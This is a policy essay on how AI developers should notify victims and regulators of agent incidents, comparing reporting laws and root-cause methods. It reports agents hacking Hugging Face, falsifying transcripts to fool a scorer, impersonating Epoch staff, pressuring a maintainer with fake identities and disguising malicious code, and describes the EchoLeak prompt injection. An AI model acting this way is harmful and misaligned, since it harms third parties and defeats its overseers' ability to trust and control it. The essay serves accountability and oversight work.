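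Even a full notice is of little use if it goes to the wrong person. The sender should put "unauthorised access" in the subject line, contact a named security officer, and telephone if nobody replies within a few hours. If the victim is a public body, it makes sense to copy in the national cybersecurity agency. Kwon drew much the same lesson about using all the right channels. Some victims are hard to find. Fortune reports that Anthropic was still trying to reach one when it published in July.

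An unexpected email about a break-in, with attachments and a request to change passwords, looks very much like phishing. The notice should invite the recipient to call a number listed on the developer's public website and should never ask anyone to log in through a link.

### Reasons for waiting

Developers have reason to investigate before notifying anyone, because false alarms take up other people's time. After receiving OpenAI's email, Services Australia had analysts work overnight and called in penetration testers. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If it had written to every site that appeared oddly in an agent's logs, the number would probably be far higher, and recipients would start to ignore the notices.

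This is a reason to warn victims once the evidence reaches a threshold, rather than when the investigation ends. A workable rule is to send the warning once the developer has a record of its agent accessing something non-public, changing something, or submitting false information to a real recipient. Warnings about failed attempts can wait a little longer. OpenAI had evidently passed this threshold by 12 August, when it documented the Medicare incident. OpenAI should also apply the rule to each victim separately. Its wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, so a victim could wait a very long time for it to end.

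Unpatched flaws are a good reason to keep quiet in public, because other attackers could use the details, but the affected party needs to hear sooner, since it is usually the only one that can fix its own system. If the flaw is in software that many organisations use, the software's maker also has to know. Anthropic gave unpatched flaws as one reason for leaving names out of its October report, along with the organisations' wishes. It had notified every government agency involved before publishing.

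Police sometimes ask a breached company to say nothing for a while to avoid alerting a suspect. That makes sense when a person has hijacked the agent and might destroy evidence. It makes much less sense when the agent acted without instructions and the developer has already stopped it, because no suspect is left to alert. A developer that receives such a request should get it in writing, with an end date, and ask whether it covers the victim too, since it should normally cover only the public.

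Legal exposure may matter more than any of these, though companies are less likely to mention it. Hoefer points out that a candid report reveals what a company knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Staged notice reduces the problem somewhat, because the early warning can cover only what happened and what the recipient should do, leaving fault for later. Lawyers should approve the template in advance, so that negotiating the wording doesn't delay an urgent warning, such as one about a stolen password that still works.

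### When to tell the public

Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that it did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies much earlier, which would make its record considerably better, but it is hard to give the benefit of the doubt to a company that discloses an incident only when a newspaper asks about it. Fischer and Presta use the case to argue for clearer duties to report, since companies now largely decide for themselves what to disclose and when.

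Affected parties do not always want fast publication. The Australian documents show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before the government was ready. Their agency still had systems to secure, and ministers needed to be able to answer questions. A victim may also ask to stay anonymous. The two sides can reasonably agree on a date, provided the victim can't postpone publication indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

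The best argument for a fairly early date is that other people can act on the news. Anthropic said that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to search its own test records. Within about a week, it found three intrusions that neither it nor the victims had noticed. If OpenAI had waited two months, the victims would probably have remained unaware for most of that time. A short public statement would have been enough to prompt the search, since Anthropic only needed to know that this could happen in a test.

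A sensible order is therefore to warn the affected party as soon as the threshold is met, publish a brief statement within a week or two, and hold back technical details until the flaw is fixed. The company can name the victim only if the victim agrees, but it should say how many organisations were affected. It can also publish its agents' network addresses so that others can search their logs for them, unless doing so would identify the victim.

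### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In November, two small organisations disclosed an incident unusually openly. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They tried to exploit the site and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they realised it was a copy and twice returned to the real site. Nobody was harmed.

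Both organisations published reports on 13 November, Epoch on the attempted exploits and Trajectory on its response. No law required either to do so. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Readers can compare accounts from the party that ran the agents and the party affected, which is rare.

Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Consent is the hardest to apply, because an evaluator can ask permission from the sites it plans to use but not from every site an agent might reach. In practice, the evaluator therefore has to block the agent from all other sites. Monitoring needs a named deputy, as the medical leave showed. Full reporting would be more useful with a deadline and a named recipient, because a thorough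 report would meet the standard even if it arrived after three months, when it would do little for the victim.

Neely thinks both organisations stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. This pressure works only when the victim knows about the incident. The Philadelphia police and the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure did not know, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email. In such cases, a developer can stay silent with little fear of contradiction. Voluntary disclosure is encouraging, but it is least dependable when victims are unlikely to learn of the incident any other way.

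### What victims get from the official guidance

Parnes's complaint that the US guidance leaves victims exposed also applies to notices. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties, but none of the ten practices covers what a hospital or police department should do when it receives a notice.

In the agencies' defence, the developer has the logs and the power to stop the agent, so victims benefit when it behaves well. A victim can also follow ordinary breach procedure, which covers most of what it has to do. It would still help to have a page of advice for the recipient of a notice about an agent:

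1. Confirm by telephone that the notice is genuine, then treat it as a breach and not as a tip about a possible flaw.
2. Preserve logs from well before the date the developer gives, because its first estimate may be wrong.
3. Replace every credential the agent could have reached, even if the developer believes it took none.
4. Ask for a complete record of the agent's actions on your systems, and whether other agents shared what it found.
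5. Ask where the developer keeps copies of your data, who can read them, and whether any have gone into training.

The last request is specific to AI agents. Whatever an agent reads can end up in its transcript, and a developer may store that transcript with millions of others and use some of them to train later models. Deleting the transcript immediately would destroy evidence, so the victim should ask the developer to isolate the copies so they can't be used for training, and to delete them when the investigation is over.

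## Reporting to governments: who must report what, and how fast

OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models. According to GovAI, California officials said the same incident fell below the reporting threshold in their state's AI safety law. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it to the EU. Whether a company must report such an incident depends on a few phrases in laws that predate any known case of an agent breaking into another company.

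A reporting law has to specify who must report, what triggers the duty, who receives the report, how long the reporter has, and when that period starts. A 72-hour deadline that starts when managers "determine" that they have an incident can end later than a five-day deadline that starts at the first suspicion.

### What cybersecurity law requires

The EU's NIS2 directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud computing. They must report significant incidents to a national response team or authority. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of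 that notification. The early warning must state whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which is hard to answer when the incident involves an AI agent.

A directive takes effect through national laws. EU countries had until October 2024 to pass theirs, and many were late, so a company has to check the rules in each country where it operates.

The American counterpart has yet to take effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA. Under the rule, critical infrastructure companies will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026. It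 sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October, with the reporting deadlines settled but the scope still open, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the review was still under way. These four years of delay suggest that a new AI reporting law may not produce reports quickly.

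Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), the disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company itself decides whether an incident is material, but it may not delay that decision unreasonably. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so the rule may soon apply to it.

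All 50 US states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The architecture firm whose hijacked email agent sent client records to a stranger should look at these laws first, because they apply to it whether or not AI was involved, and the AI laws below are unlikely to cover it.

These laws generally require the organisation whose systems or data an intruder accessed to report the incident. That works when the intruder is a criminal, because criminals won't report themselves. But when the intruder is a developer's own agent, the duty still falls mostly on the victim, even though the developer may know far more about what happened.

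### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts the reporting duty on the developer. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be in that group on 26 January. Anthropic and Google were missing, presumably because outsiders could not establish how much computing went into training their models.

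A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

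A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Three of the four categories therefore apply only when somebody has already been harmed.

The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline is of limited use because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent has escaped and is about to shut down a hospital's ventilators. Read literally, the law would not require a report until a patient was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

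The report is short and gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Merken and Scarcella report that fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation.

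New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but define an incident in essentially the same way as California, according to Fischer and Presta. Under the New York law, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's announcement. A company that takes three weeks to reach that conclusion could therefore meet New York's deadline but report later than California would allow, because California counts from discovery.

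The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It would have covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the behaviour gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This wording is close to the federal definition of a control incident and might have covered several of the summer's cases. Later negotiations aligned the law with California's.

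The RAISE Act also created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, support the law but think it is badly suited to agents, because its coverage depends on the money and computing used to train the model. They would rather base coverage on how independently an agent works, where it runs and which tools it has. They also want reporting duties to extend along the chain of companies that put an agent to use, because some agents are built on freely downloadable models, whose developers cannot see what happens after the download. Their criticism is fair, since the web design company whose agent deleted a customer's database owes no report under any of the three state laws, regardless of how many databases the agent deleted.

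### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers (roughly, developers) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has existed since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports.

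A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms, counted from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft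 have signed, but Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta, which has disclosed escapes of its own, still has to obey Article 55, which requires reporting "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A company that only uses the system must tell the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident.

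Latham & Watkins explain that, under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the link between the system and the harm can be indirect. A wrong medical analysis by an AI system would count even if the harm came only after a doctor had acted on it. This matters for agents, whose actions often cause damage through several other systems or people.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the first major amendment to the Act delayed them until December 2027 at the earliest. The amendment entered into force in summer 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, 2026). Article 73 will have little to apply to until the high-risk rules start.

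### The duties side by side

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident affecting their services | National response team or authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, then a month for the final report | In force through national laws |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | Awaiting final rule |
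| SEC rule (US) | Public companies | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | The public, through an SEC filing | Four business days after deciding it is material | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Essentially as in California | State government; DIGIT monitors | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
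| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Essentially as in California | State government | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay | In force |
| Code of Practice for Article 55 | Signatories | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
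| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | Postponed in practice |

One event can trigger several of these deadlines. If a hospital's agent leaked patient records in Germany, the hospital might have to send a NIS2 warning within 24 hours and a data protection report within 72, while the model's developer worked out whether Article 55 applied. An on-call engineer can't be expected to decide at three in the morning whether a power cut is "irreversible", so lawyers should reduce the table in advance to a page that lists the laws covering the company, the event that triggers each deadline, the address to write to and the person who sends the report.

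### The US federal government asks but cannot yet require

No federal law specifically targets companies like OpenAI or Anthropic, and none generally requires them to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company finding alarming behaviour in testing may not have to report it to anyone if there is no data breach, consumer harm, effect on investors or industry-specific rule. One bill proposed in Congress would make AI companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

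The executive branch has used softer means. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Fischer and Presta, the signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits. These commitments may prevent incidents, but they do not create a statutory duty to report them.

The Super Intelligence Force's demand of 9 October for immediate disclosure is not a statute either, and it is hard to enforce without a definition of an incident or a named recipient. The task force seems to have recognised this. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how laboratories should alert federal officials to breaches and other incidents. The government was still building that process in early November.

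The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published key practices that offer a voluntary channel for reporting control incidents and near misses to all three agencies. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to bypass its safeguards. A developer with a doubtful case can use the voluntary channel now, but this may not satisfy the states. SB 53 lets a federal standard replace the California report only if the state has formally designated that standard as at least equivalent.

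The government can also demand information. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Companies must comply with these demands, but an agency can send one only after it has some reason to ask, so they do little to reveal incidents that nobody outside the company has heard of.

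### The Hugging Face incident under each law

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. Each deadline in the table runs from that day, including deadlines under laws that did not apply or had not yet taken effect.

| Law | Did OpenAI owe a report about Hugging Face? | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Probably not; any duty was Hugging Face's | 21 July |
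| CIRCIA | No, because the rule was not in force | 23 July |
| SEC rule | Apparently not, as a privately held company | 24 July, if it judged the incident material at once |
| SB 53 | No, according to state officials | 4 August |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No; they had not started, and the definition would probably exclude it | 23 July |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | 25 July, under the Code of Practice |

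OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July. If every law had applied, it could have met all the deadlines by sending roughly the same text to each authority that day. But the deadlines would not have shortened the eight days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected.

**California.** The categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. Damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, is closer to applying than it first appears. Agents falsified parts of some transcripts, and inside OpenAI they obtained credentials for a security tool's sensors. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

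Even so, the falsifying agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and there is little sign that they meant to deceive OpenAI's staff. To be reportable, the episode would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The officials' conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of the law, but it shows a flaw in the law, which is meant to address loss of control over AI yet did not require a report when about 700 agents attacked another company for days without their developer's knowledge.

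In California, it made no difference that the main model was an unreleased research prototype. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it has been released, and the report form includes a specific question about internal use.

One of OpenAI's two possible arguments for not reporting the attack to the European Union's AI Office was that it did not amount to a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the attack, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. Theft of personal data could change this, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the public accounts mainly describe the theft of credentials and source code.

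However, the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting them. The guidelines are not binding, and a voluntary code can't change the Act. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it would have to show a breach of the Act itself. Still, OpenAI signed the code, so it could hardly claim not to know that cyberattacks count as serious incidents.

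The other argument was that the Act did not apply to the test. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. This exemption has divided lawmakers and lawyers since the summer (MLex, 2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act very clearly does not cover testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that somebody had put into service.

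A Commission official, speaking anonymously, took a middle position. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but considers it enforceable once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Act's preamble gives this view some support, since it refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, but a preamble cannot override the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion seems aimed at planned product trials and fits an accidental escape poorly.

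The two models may also have different legal positions. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product, so OpenAI could not easily claim to have been testing it before release. OpenAI had never put the research prototype on the market and did not intend to. In August, Constantin was already warning that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the work.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. They seem right. A commercial model took part, the attack reached outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had signed a code that treats cyberattacks as reportable. If the prototype had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, although the harm to Hugging Face would have been about the same. Developers run many of their riskiest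 tests before release, so exempting that period could leave out the incidents regulators most need to hear about. GovAI recommends that reporting laws explicitly include training, evaluation and internal use.

OpenAI did report, whatever its view of the law. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code of Practice made this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The date the report arrived is not publicly known. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", but this may only mean that the AI Office had not passed the report on to Parliament.

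The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring. A request for information does not establish a breach, and neither company was known to have broken the Act when Bot Mutiny reviewed the case on 19 October.

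According to Bot Mutiny, a legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the same incident under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A company can therefore be sued in a state over an incident it did not have to report to that state.

**What OpenAI did not report.** OpenAI seems to have read the European duty narrowly in its other cases. In May its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum, and outside researchers say others tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, an online store of software packages. OpenAI could not confirm the RubyGems claim and said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks. It reported neither incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

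The accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German site. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), which is about that site, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took the report to be about the site. Euractiv's account is more likely to be correct, because it came out eleven days later and distinguishes the three incidents. It says OpenAI had reported only the Hugging Face incident. If so, regulators heard about the most publicised case from the company and about the other two from outsiders, which is a poor result for a system meant to give them early warning.

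A developer could avoid much of this argument by reporting doubtful cases briefly and stating that it does not accept that it was required to report them. A one-page report takes little work, but it gives the regulator something to ask questions about, which is presumably why companies hesitate.

### Whether mandatory disclosure works

AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent incidents. The closest evidence in computer security comes from state laws on data breaches. California's took effect in 2003, and other states followed at different times, which made it possible to compare states before and after they acted. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) does this using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It controls for lasting differences between states and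 for nationwide changes.

The paper found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. It puts the share of known identity thefts that come from corporate breaches at up to 35 per cent, so the laws would reduce all identity theft by at most about 2 per cent. That would still spare a lot of people, and requiring a letter is relatively cheap.

The figure relies on complaints, which are an imperfect measure. Most victims never file one, and people who have just received a breach notice may be more likely to do so, which could hide part of the benefit. A company that had to notify its customers in California might also notify them everywhere, which would make the states without a law look more like those with one. It is also hard to tell from the study whether people protected themselves after a warning or companies improved their security to avoid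 having to send one.

The distinction matters for AI because the new laws mostly send reports to a government office in confidence. Such a report to California does not warn victims or embarrass the company, so neither explanation applies directly. It could still help if officials pass on warnings or spot a pattern. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes improving systems to prevent repeats among the uses of incident reports, but someone still has to make those improvements after the report arrives.

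A study of American mines is some evidence that publicity affects companies. Since 2010 mine owners that report to the SEC have had to include safety records in their financial reports, even though the records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared their mines with those of other owners and found that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, but also lowered productivity by about 0.9 per cent. A similar AI law would probably have a smaller effect, because mining injuries are much easier to count than agent incidents and inspectors visit mines whether or not the owner reports anything.

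Companies also tend not to disclose attacks when they have a choice. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that US companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but others later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of a disclosed attack, but by about 3.6 per cent when a withheld one was discovered. Investors may partly have been penalising secrecy, but the difference also suggests that companies withhold the more serious attacks. This supports a legal duty to report, with a threshold that someone other than the company can check.

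In AI, the best evidence so far comes from one voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records and find three intrusions. A confidential report to a state office would not have prompted that search unless the office had passed on a warning.

Shorter deadlines will probably help less than their prominence in these laws suggests. Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before detection, so a 72-hour deadline for telling the police would have cut the total delay only from 81 days to 75. Searching old logs every month would probably have saved far more time.

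Researchers will find it hard to repeat Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's method when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. A handful of developers run their agents everywhere, so there will be no unaffected group of companies for comparison. Researchers should still be able to compare how long developers took to detect and report incidents before and after January 2027, provided developers record both dates. California's first annual summary could be an early source, but it may be empty because no agent breakout has clearly met the state's threshold.

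## Finding out why the agent did it

A final incident report usually has to give a cause, but the rules seldom explain how to find one. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for developers to provide a root-cause analysis, although the EU had not yet described how to do one or what information to base it on.

"The model misbehaved" is the easiest answer and often a true one, but it only restates the incident and doesn't show what to change. "Human error" has the same weakness in aviation, so the industry sorts causes into four levels using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. An investigator who stops at pilot error has examined only the lowest level, unsafe acts. Above it are the conditions the pilot was working in, then supervision, then the way the organisation runs.

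The scheme reflects a systems-safety view, in which an accident happens only when several conditions occur together. Many of these conditions are harmless alone, and removing one may be enough to prevent the accident.

### An attack with several causes

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

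In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no real-world harm. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

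UK AISI named several conditions that contributed:

- The agent was persistent, and the task was hard.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the task had no permitted solution.
- UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so that agents could download tools.
- Nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise as it ran.
- The instructions did not forbid deceiving people or acting against them online.

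The open internet access also resulted from a management decision. UK AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

No single item on the list explains the attack. The exercise had internet access throughout, but agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs. The faulty instructions don't explain it on their own either, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

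### Three kinds of factor

A list like UK AISI's depends on what the investigators think to look for. Ezell and colleagues offer a more systematic method, which divides possible causes into three types. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. The table matches each subtype with the records most likely to confirm it. Its examples of cognitive errors follow a coding assistant adding card payments to a website.

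| Factor | Subtype | Example | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data | Users reward agreeable answers, so the model learns to flatter | Training documentation, change logs |
| System | Learning methods | An adjustment to the model damages an unrelated ability | Change logs for each version |
| System | System prompt | The standing instructions leave out something about the agent's role | The exact prompt |
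| System | Scaffolding | A security filter misses hidden instructions | Logs of each software component |
| Contextual | Task definition | The request is ambiguous or conflicts with another | The user's instructions |
| Contextual | Tools | The agent has more access than the task needs | Tool permissions, results and errors |
| Contextual | Information | A web page is false, or the agent cannot open it | Copies of what the agent read |
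| Cognitive | Observation | The assistant overlooks existing code and writes a duplicate | Written reasoning, compared with the inputs |
| Cognitive | Understanding | It does not grasp that a subscription means repeated billing | Written reasoning |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | It builds its own card form when a safer one is available | Written reasoning, including rejected options |
| Cognitive | Action execution | Its plan is sound, but its code does not handle errors | Actions and tool results |

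Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for flaws that an observer can see in the agent's output, and do not assume that agents think like people. They place cognitive errors closest to the incident but trace them back to the system and its context, so an investigator who finds one still has to ask what produced it.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch the instructions or stop the data from leaving. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

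The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labelling of untrusted text might prevent the first error, but the second probably requires different training. Public advisories do not establish which error occurred. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the records of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

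None of the three categories is specifically about management, which takes up the top half of the aviation scheme. Investigators using the table alone could easily miss UK AISI's delay in reconsidering internet access. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving organisational context as well, including the assumptions staff made about risk, who approved what, and how concerns were meant to reach senior people. A company can add management as a fourth category.

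### What METR wants an investigation to answer

METR, the research organisation whose president testified to Congress in October, had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out what METR thinks an investigation should establish:

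1. Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on?
2. How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
3. Did the agent take steps to deceive anyone, did several copies collude, and might it have done something worse in other circumstances?
4. Did particular training runs reward the behaviour?
5. Would the developer's planned fix reliably deal with that cause?

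A company with good logs can answer question 1 within days. Question 4 is much harder because it requires training records that only the developer has. A deployer investigating alone can therefore expect to explain the context fairly well but the model's tendencies poorly.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. For the full investigation, investigators would need to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR would prefer the investigators to be independent of the company.

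### Four ways to test an explanation

The transcript is the natural place to start, but it can mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real companies during tests because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly said this in the transcripts. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic regretted treating Claude's statements as sufficient evidence of what Claude believed.

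Those experiments began by replaying the scenario many times, since a single run shows only one of the things a model might do. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but in most replays it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Investigators can also change one feature at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. In another of these incidents, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a real public site. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to this plan, adding evidence that the site was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. In a separate condition, Anthropic added a line stating outright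 that the host was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

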